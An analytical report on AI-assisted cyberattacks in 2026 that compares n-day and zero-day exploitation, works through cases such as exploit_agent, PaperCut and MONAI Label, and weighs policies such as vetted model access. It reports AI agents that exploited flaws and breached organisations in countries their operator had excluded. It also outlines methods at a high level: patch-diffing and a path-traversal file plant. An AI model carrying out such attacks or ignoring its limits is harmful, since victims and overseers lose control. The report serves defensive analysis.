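Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, has reported a negative average time-to-exploit. That average includes both zero-days and n-days, so it can be negative even when many of the flaws were n-days. For example, if attackers first used six flaws 20 days before their patches and four flaws 15 days after, the average would be minus 6 days. A negative average does mean that some organisations had no chance to patch before the first attacks, but it doesn't measure how long most victims had, because it counts only the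 first exploitation of each flaw.

### Five cases from 2026

Five cases give a better idea of how attackers use AI. The table sorts them by kind of flaw and strength of defence, though the judgements about defence are rough.

| Case | Flaw when attacked | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| BeyondTrust remote-access software | N-day | Probably well defended |
| exploit_agent | N-day | Mostly weakly defended |
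| PaperCut print servers | Zero-day, then n-day | Mostly weakly defended |
| Web administration tool | Zero-day | Mixed |
| MONAI Label imaging server | Zero-day | Weakly defended |

In the BeyondTrust case, defenders used an automated AI research agent, Hacktron AI, to find a flaw in software that companies use to give staff and suppliers remote access to sensitive systems. The flaw let anyone run commands on the server without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven days. The attackers stole data and installed malicious software, including programs that mine cryptocurrency.

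Companies that buy such software tend to have security staff, and a four-day delay in patching is hardly neglect. The attacks therefore count as n-day attacks on well-defended targets. Greig and Markovic report that AI found the flaw, but not that attackers used AI to exploit it. Still, the case shows how a defender's discovery can create an n-day. This may become common, because half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws.

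The clearest case of AI exploiting n-days came to light in November. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a program Google found on an attacker's exposed server. The program used several language models to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When the comparison pointed to a likely flaw, the program drafted an exploit and launched it automatically.

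This is patch comparison without human approval of the result. Google's researchers suggest that the task suits AI because a patched flaw leaves a limited amount of material to study. Two months earlier, Google had said it knew of no fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets, a statement that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) withdrew. However, attacking websites through patched flaws is not very advanced, so the case does not refute the NCSC's 2025 forecast about fully automated advanced attacks.

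The same server held victims' data, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. The server also held scripts for removing other attackers' webshells, the small programs that intruders leave on a web server so they can return. The operator evidently expected to break into sites that other attackers had already breached, which suggests that many of these sites were badly defended. The case proves that the method exists, but Riley doesn't give the number of victims, so the case is little help in judging how much harm the method has done.

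The PaperCut attacks began with zero-days and became a mass campaign after the patch. PaperCut makes print management software that is widely used in schools. In late August, attackers were combining two previously unknown flaws, one to skip the login and the other to run code. *PaperCut Releases Emergency Patch for Exploited Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 28 August that the company was urging customers to install its patches. Security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure.

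Four days after disclosure, an attacker who apparently spoke Russian began a much larger campaign. *Agents Gone Wild*, by GreyNoise, a firm that monitors internet attacks, puts the total at 440 servers in 48 countries. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, reports that the attacker built a private copy of a vulnerable network to practise on and used a commercial internet-scanning service to make a list of targets. AI agents running on OpenAI's Codex tool and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek then did most of the break-ins.

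The attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a real victim's server in under four hours. During the automated campaign, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. At one American high school, they took control of the whole Windows network seven minutes after first gaining access.

The AI agents collected passwords or other login details from 280 victims, but took full control of the network at only 12, about 3% of the 395 organisations that GreyNoise could identify. They also broke into organisations in countries the attacker had told them to avoid, including Russia and China. In The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026), an analyst at the security firm Blackpoint said the campaign's purpose was still unknown. If the attacker sells the access to a ransomware gang, most of the harm is still to come.

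Education accounted for 204 of the victims. GreyNoise attributes this to PaperCut's customer base, since the attacker seems to have hit whatever was reachable. Both flaws count as zero-days under Google's definition, but the 395 organisations were hit after patches were available. The case therefore supports the zero-day view when counting flaws but mostly the n-day view when counting victims.

In May, Google announced that it had found the first publicly documented zero-day exploit built with AI. According to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, a criminal group had used language models to find a logic flaw in a popular open-source web tool for administering computer systems. Automated tools often miss this kind of flaw. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password.

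The criminals planned mass exploitation, and Google may have prevented it. SC Media reports that Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and worked with the maker to disrupt the operation. The exploit still required a valid username and password, so the likely victims were organisations that had turned on two-factor authentication but had a password compromised. These organisations were more careful than the neglected ones that the n-day view focuses on.

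When a working zero-day costs millions, its owner has reason to use it sparingly, because each additional victim raises the chance that someone will discover it. A criminal who can cheaply find another has less reason to hold back. Google Threat Intelligence Group expects cheaper zero-days to lead to mass exploitation and ransomware campaigns that use them. If that happens, mass exploitation will no longer mainly affect systems whose owners haven't installed available patches.

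**MONAI Label.** In September, an attacker's AI agents found a zero-day in MONAI Label, an open-source server that research teams use to mark up medical scans. Amazon's security team learned of it because the attacker had left the agents' control panel open on the internet. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source program for testing defences. The attacker gave them a list of university servers in East Asia and one goal, to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*). Amazon has moderate confidence that the attacker has links to China.

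Most of what the agents tried failed. They spent 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database, including an attempt to use Log4Shell, a well-known flaw from 2021 (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*). On another server, they tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations without success. But on the server running MONAI Label, they went from mapping the application to writing their own files on the machine in about 11 minutes.

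The server had a simple flaw in how it saved uploaded images. It added a name supplied by the user to the address of its storage folder without checking that the result was still inside the folder, so a carefully chosen name could put a file elsewhere. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), the agents used this in a later session to plant a file that the programming language Python runs whenever it starts. They then triggered a training feature that started Python, which gave them complete control of the server. Amazon believes the agents broke into a second university in the same way, but has not confirmed it.

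Neither view focuses on this kind of case, a low-effort zero-day in obscure software. The server requires no login by default. The developers corrected the source code on 19 October, but by late November they had still not released a patched version, and the newest release dated from 2024. The American cybersecurity agency CISA nevertheless gave federal agencies until 26 November to deal with the flaw. Organisations had to turn on the login, block outside access or correct the code themselves.

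The campaign also suggests that known flaws are not always the easier way in. The agents tried a known flaw, passwords and a new flaw, and only the new flaw worked. One campaign against a handful of servers cannot establish a general rule, but it shows that a badly written program may be easier to break into than a patched one, even when nobody has published its flaws.

### Passwords and the AI companies' reports

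Many AI-assisted intrusions do not require a software flaw. In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in over 55 countries. The firewalls' login pages were open to the internet and protected by weak passwords without multi-factor authentication. Amazon saw no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls. The attacker usually moved on to an easier target after meeting better defences.

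The 600 firewalls outnumber the 440 PaperCut servers. The firewall attacker succeeded by trying common passwords on many devices, whereas the agents in the MONAI Label campaign failed with 30,000 combinations on one server. AI makes the first approach easier by automating the work that follows each successful login. Stolen passwords also still work after a patch, so a school that updated PaperCut after the attack remains open to the same intruder until it changes the passwords the agents collected.

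AI companies have reported a similar mixture of methods. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a criminal who used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The tool scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, gathered passwords and helped decide how much money to demand.

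In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more ambitious operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group aimed Claude Code at about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The model looked for flaws, wrote exploits and sorted stolen data, but the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

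OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Its February 2026 report dealt largely with scams and influence operations. These findings fit the n-day view better than the zero-day view, but most predate the models that became good at finding zero-days in 2026. The May and September cases show that OpenAI's conclusion no longer holds for attackers in general.

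### What the public record misses

Each company sees mainly its own users and customers. Anthropic can study what people ask Claude to do but cannot see an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine. The PaperCut attacker used OpenAI's tool with another company's model, so OpenAI may have seen little of the campaign. Google and Amazon see attacks on their customers and what their researchers find on the open internet.

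Careless attackers are probably overrepresented too. Investigators learned about exploit_agent and the MONAI Label campaign because the operators left their own servers exposed. A more careful group using the same tools would have left much less evidence. None of the five cases involved an expensive zero-day in a phone, browser or cloud service, but spy agencies work to hide such exploits, so their absence is only weak evidence that AI-built ones are rare.

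Attacks on n-days also go unreported. A small clinic that finds its files locked may restore them from a backup and never learn how the intruder got in. Even when investigators identify the flaw, they often cannot tell whether AI wrote the exploit, because the code may look the same either way.

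## Weakly defended organisations and the policies each view supports

### Why some organisations patch late

Hospitals, factories and small organisations often have practical reasons for leaving old flaws open. A hospital scanner may run on an ordinary Windows computer, but the hospital cannot update it like an office laptop. The manufacturer has to test each update first, because a faulty one could stop a scan or distort an image. A hospital that installs an update without approval may lose the manufacturer's support. Regulators are less of an obstacle, because the US Food and Drug Administration generally does not need to review updates that only improve a device's security.

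Some equipment also lasts longer than the support for its software. Microsoft ended free security updates for Windows 10 in October 2025, after ten years, and many scanners last longer than that. Organisations can buy up to three more years of updates, at a price that starts at $61 per computer and doubles each year.

For industrial operators, the main obstacle to patching is downtime. Updating the controller of a pump or furnace usually means restarting it, so engineers wait for a planned maintenance shutdown, which may be a year away. Small organisations often have nobody assigned to install patches.

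Large organisations are slow to patch too, at least compared with attackers. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* reports that one attacker built an exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public and aimed it at government systems. A researcher at the security firm Dream called this "faster than most patch approval processes even convene".

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* measures how long organisations take to patch flaws that the US government lists as under attack. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch them fully, up from 32 a year earlier. They fully patched only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%. The median probably covers only completed patches, in which case the typical delay is longer. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found in October 2026 that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Infosecurity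 Magazine.

Organisations are patching more than before, but the number of flaws to fix has grown faster. Security Point Break (2026), summarising Verizon's data, reports that organisations proactively fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30% more than the year before, while the total number of instances rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that these data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding, so AI cannot explain the backlog. AI has probably made the backlog worse since then. Microsoft fixed a record 600 or more flaws in July 2026.

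### Harm to hospitals, factories and small organisations

Exploiting a flaw is now the most common way into an organisation in Verizon's data, ahead of phishing and stolen passwords. The share varies a good deal between groups:

| Group | Confirmed breaches | Began with an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | more than 22,000 | 31% |
| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 38% |
| Small and medium-sized businesses | 7,152 | 26% |
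| Finance and insurance | 1,300 | 22% |
| Healthcare | 1,438 | 20% |

The n-day view describes factories well, but it describes hospitals less well than its supporters tend to assume. Healthcare has a persistent problem with staff mistakes, and exploited flaws account for a smaller share of breaches there than in banking. The figures for exploited flaws also combine n-days with zero-days.

Hospitals stand out more for the consequences of a break-in, because they cannot treat patients properly without their computer systems. In 2024, a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, forced them to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. A year later, one of the hospital trusts confirmed that a long wait for a blood result had contributed to a patient's death.

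Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds* reports that smaller firms made up 96% of known ransomware victims. Most of these victims are therefore organisations with few security staff, but the figure does not show that smaller firms run a higher risk than large ones, since well over 90% of all businesses are small or medium-sized. According to Verizon, as quoted in the Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report*, attackers often pick such victims because they happen to find an opening. In 38% of cases the opening was a compromised password or other login detail, and in 29% it was an unpatched flaw in an edge device, such as an internet-facing firewall.

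AI may extend these attacks to even smaller targets. Caruana argues in *Stop saying AI hacked the system* (2026) that attacks have become so cheap that a victim worth a few hundred dollars is profitable. Caruana offers no data for this, but the median ransom payment in Verizon's data was $139,875, so ransomware gangs have room to target victims who would pay much less.

Espionage was a motive in 71% of breaches at utilities, compared with none at small firms. Spies are more likely than criminals to have zero-days and to consider a single target worth the expense of using one, so utilities have reason to worry about both zero-days and known, unpatched flaws.

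### WannaCry

The WannaCry attack of 2017 exploited a flaw that began as a zero-day and did most of its known damage as an n-day. The US National Security Agency had found the flaw in the way Windows shares files and built an exploit for it, EternalBlue, which it reportedly kept secret for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen exploit. On 12 May, attackers whom Britain and the US later identified as North Korean released WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread between machines without anyone clicking on anything.

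When WannaCry hit the NHS in May 2017, the patch for the flaw it exploited was 59 days old, and the NHS's central IT body had told hospitals to install it. Most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so old equipment was not the main problem. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, along with almost 600 GP surgeries. Patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The government later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million.

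An organisation that patched in 43 days, the median Verizon currently reports, would have finished 16 days before WannaCry struck, while one that took three months would still have been vulnerable.

Prompt patching would have stopped WannaCry inside the NHS, which supports the n-day view. But the attackers used an exploit that an intelligence agency had secretly developed and failed to protect, so better control of zero-days could also have prevented the attack.

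Attackers today may not need a leaked exploit. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model 21 patches for the core of Windows, without the source code, and the model turned eight of them into exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Unlike EternalBlue, these exploits work only for someone who already has access to the machine.

### Policies against mass exploitation

If most harm comes from n-days, the first priority is to get patches onto machines without relying on anyone to remember to install them. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require many manufacturers to supply security updates for as long as people are likely to use a product, normally at least five years, and to turn on automatic updates by default where that makes sense. Since September 2026, these manufacturers have also had 24 hours to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting.

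The Act does not cover medical devices, which have their own EU rules. In the US, the FDA's 2025 guidance tells manufacturers to plan for patching when they apply to sell a new device, but this does little for scanners already in hospitals. Hospitals need to replace those scanners, which is expensive, or separate them from the rest of the network, for example by letting a scanner exchange data only with the server that stores its images. Any unpatched flaw remains, but an intruder who has taken over a receptionist's computer can no longer reach it.

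Small organisations can share security staff by paying a provider to run their systems. A competent provider can patch hundreds of clients in a night. Because a careless one can expose all its clients, Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would regulate the larger providers. The US government has cut back on shared services. In September 2025 it stopped funding a centre that had given state and local governments free warnings and monitoring, and the centre now charges membership fees.

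AI could do some of this work, but so far it has mostly helped software makers. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Just Gave Defenders a Firehose. They’re Already Drowning* (2026) points out that hospitals and local governments receive better-patched software from the large vendors but not the AI that improved it. This is an early form of the divide between defenders that the NCSC predicted. The US health research agency ARPA-H has been working since 2024 on software that would test patches on simulated hospital equipment and then install them. That would help because hospitals usually know that a patch exists but not whether it is safe to install.

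Caruana would also hold organisations accountable for flaws in their systems. Penalties could push a negligent company to patch, but they would not give a clinic the staff to do it. Duties on vendors make more sense for small organisations because one vendor can protect thousands of customers.

The n-day view also supports safeguards on ordinary models, since exploiting a known flaw does not require the strongest model. Developers of open-weight models can do little to enforce safeguards after release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. Z.ai was more careful with the next model, GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity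 Gains*.

### Policies against new exploits

If the main danger is AI that finds new flaws, governments have to find out what such a model can do and act before it spreads. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. Britain and the US also have government institutes that test models independently.

Vetted access means giving a powerful model to approved defenders before, or instead of, releasing it to the public. Anthropic took this approach with Project Glasswing in April 2026, saying that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they can use its most capable models for security work.

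Restricting access only works if nobody steals the model. A thief who copied the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could remove its safeguards and run it anywhere, much as WannaCry's creators reused a stolen exploit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models, and the EU's AI Act requires protection against theft.

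Someone also has to fix the flaws these models find. In July 2026, the US government opened a clearinghouse for reports of AI-discovered flaws, following an executive order the month before. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage to Glasswing, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Caswell (2026), who runs OpenSSL, which maintains encryption software used across the internet, argues in *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that the shortage is of skilled people. If that is right, the donations look too small relative to the model usage.

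### What Project Glasswing achieved

The best test of vetted access so far is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Thomas Mosk. It compares 13 large US firms that had early access to Mythos Preview, including Microsoft, Google and Cisco, with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it because Anthropic bars them from all its models. The paper measures how much more the US firms' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' did from the six months before the launch to the six months after. This comparison cancels out any trend that affected both groups equally.

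The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 more flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of flaws that could do a lot of damage rose even more, to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the firms were not just reporting trivial bugs. The same calculation with a pretend launch date a year earlier showed no effect.

The direction of the effect looks more certain than its size. Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller, disclose under different rules and use other AI tools. When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms from outside China, the estimated increase was only about 40%, with weaker evidence. That comparison ends in May 2026 because some of the 26 may have gained access in June.

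Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' newly disclosed flaws a month, within three months of disclosure, both before and after the launch. Given that steady number, the firms may not have been fixing flaws before attackers could use them, even though the share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4%.

An increase in disclosures is enough to produce such a fall. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, of which 6.5, or 1.7%, were exploited. If disclosures double and attackers exploit the same number, the share drops to about 0.9%. Flaws that a firm finds by searching its own code are also less likely to be under attack already, since firms discover many zero-days only by noticing an attack.

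Mosk reaches the same conclusion and attributes the lower share to dilution. Attackers' lack of interest in the extra flaws is necessary for prevention, but it does not prove that the fixes prevented any attack, and the counts are too small to settle whether they did. The abstract is more optimistic, saying that AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". That is true, but nobody knows whether attackers would ever have found those flaws.

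After the launch, outside researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. This is more encouraging for the rest of the software industry, because less prominent software may be getting more attention from people who report what they find.

The study measures fixes by vendors, so it cannot show whether customers installed them. Large vendors kept up with the flaws they disclosed, and the main Linux distributions still shipped fixes in a median of one day. A hospital might install the same fixes months later, after the study's three-month window for attacks had closed.

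### When a fix creates an n-day

The two sets of policies conflict here because finding more flaws also creates more n-days for organisations that patch late. Suppose a product has 100 hidden flaws, of which attackers would have found ten on their own. If the maker finds and patches all 100, a customer who updates at once goes from ten dangerous flaws to none, but one who never updates goes from ten to 100, because all the flaws are now public.

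Attackers exploit only a small fraction of public flaws, so danger increases much less than the number of disclosed flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 public flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two. But Mosk found that the number of the Glasswing firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures in the comparison with large non-Chinese firms. Attackers now have more ready-made exploits to choose from, and these still work against organisations that patch late. The BeyondTrust and PaperCut attacks showed that attackers can quickly exploit newly disclosed flaws.

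Automatic updates would remove much of this conflict, but in open-source software a fix can appear in the public code before users receive the update. For *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and colleagues gave the AI model GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the exploits needed only one click from the victim. Users with automatic updates would have had nothing to install yet. Browser makers can reduce this risk by shipping fixes sooner after publishing the code. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, already keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026), but the code itself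 stays public.

Much open-source software has known flaws that have no fix yet. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's public ledger. By early November, the ledger listed 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and only 217 marked as fixed, up by 15 in two months. Checking reports takes up much of the maintainers' time. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

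The ledger makes Glasswing look less productive than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, objects that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. VulnCheck's count of 442 public flaws also suggests that the ledger is missing some fixes. Even so, volunteer open-source maintainers appear to be falling behind while large vendors keep up.

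Unfixed flaws do not stay secret indefinitely. The number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. The increase may only reflect Anthropic starting to check for duplicates, but they show that separate searches can find the same flaw, so an attacker with a comparable model could find it too.

### How much time restriction buys

Vetted access gives defenders a head start that lasts until attackers can use a model of similar strength. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found in October that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model tested, matched the cyber abilities of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the gap at four to seven months. The gap may be even shorter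 for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated a lag of 93 days on 3 December.

A lead of six to seven months is about 180 to 210 days. Researchers commonly give a vendor 90 days to prepare a fix, and the median organisation then takes 43 days to install it, at least for flaws already under attack. That leaves 47 to 77 days to find and check the flaw, which is tight but possible. If installation takes three months, little or no time is left. With a four-month lead, even the median organisation would not install the fix in time.

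The head start could last longer for an unusually strong model. Mosk cites a US government test in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 21.4 for GLM-5.2, the open-weight model Z.ai released two months after Glasswing began. But the head start could end early if someone stole the weights or a rival released a similar model with weak safeguards. It does not apply to abilities that open-weight models already have, such as turning Firefox fixes into exploits.

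Restriction therefore helps vendors most, along with customers who install their patches promptly. A hospital that needs several years to replace its scanners will still have them when open-weight models match the restricted ones. It can use the extra months to isolate the scanners from the internet and the rest of its network, which protects them against both old and new flaws.
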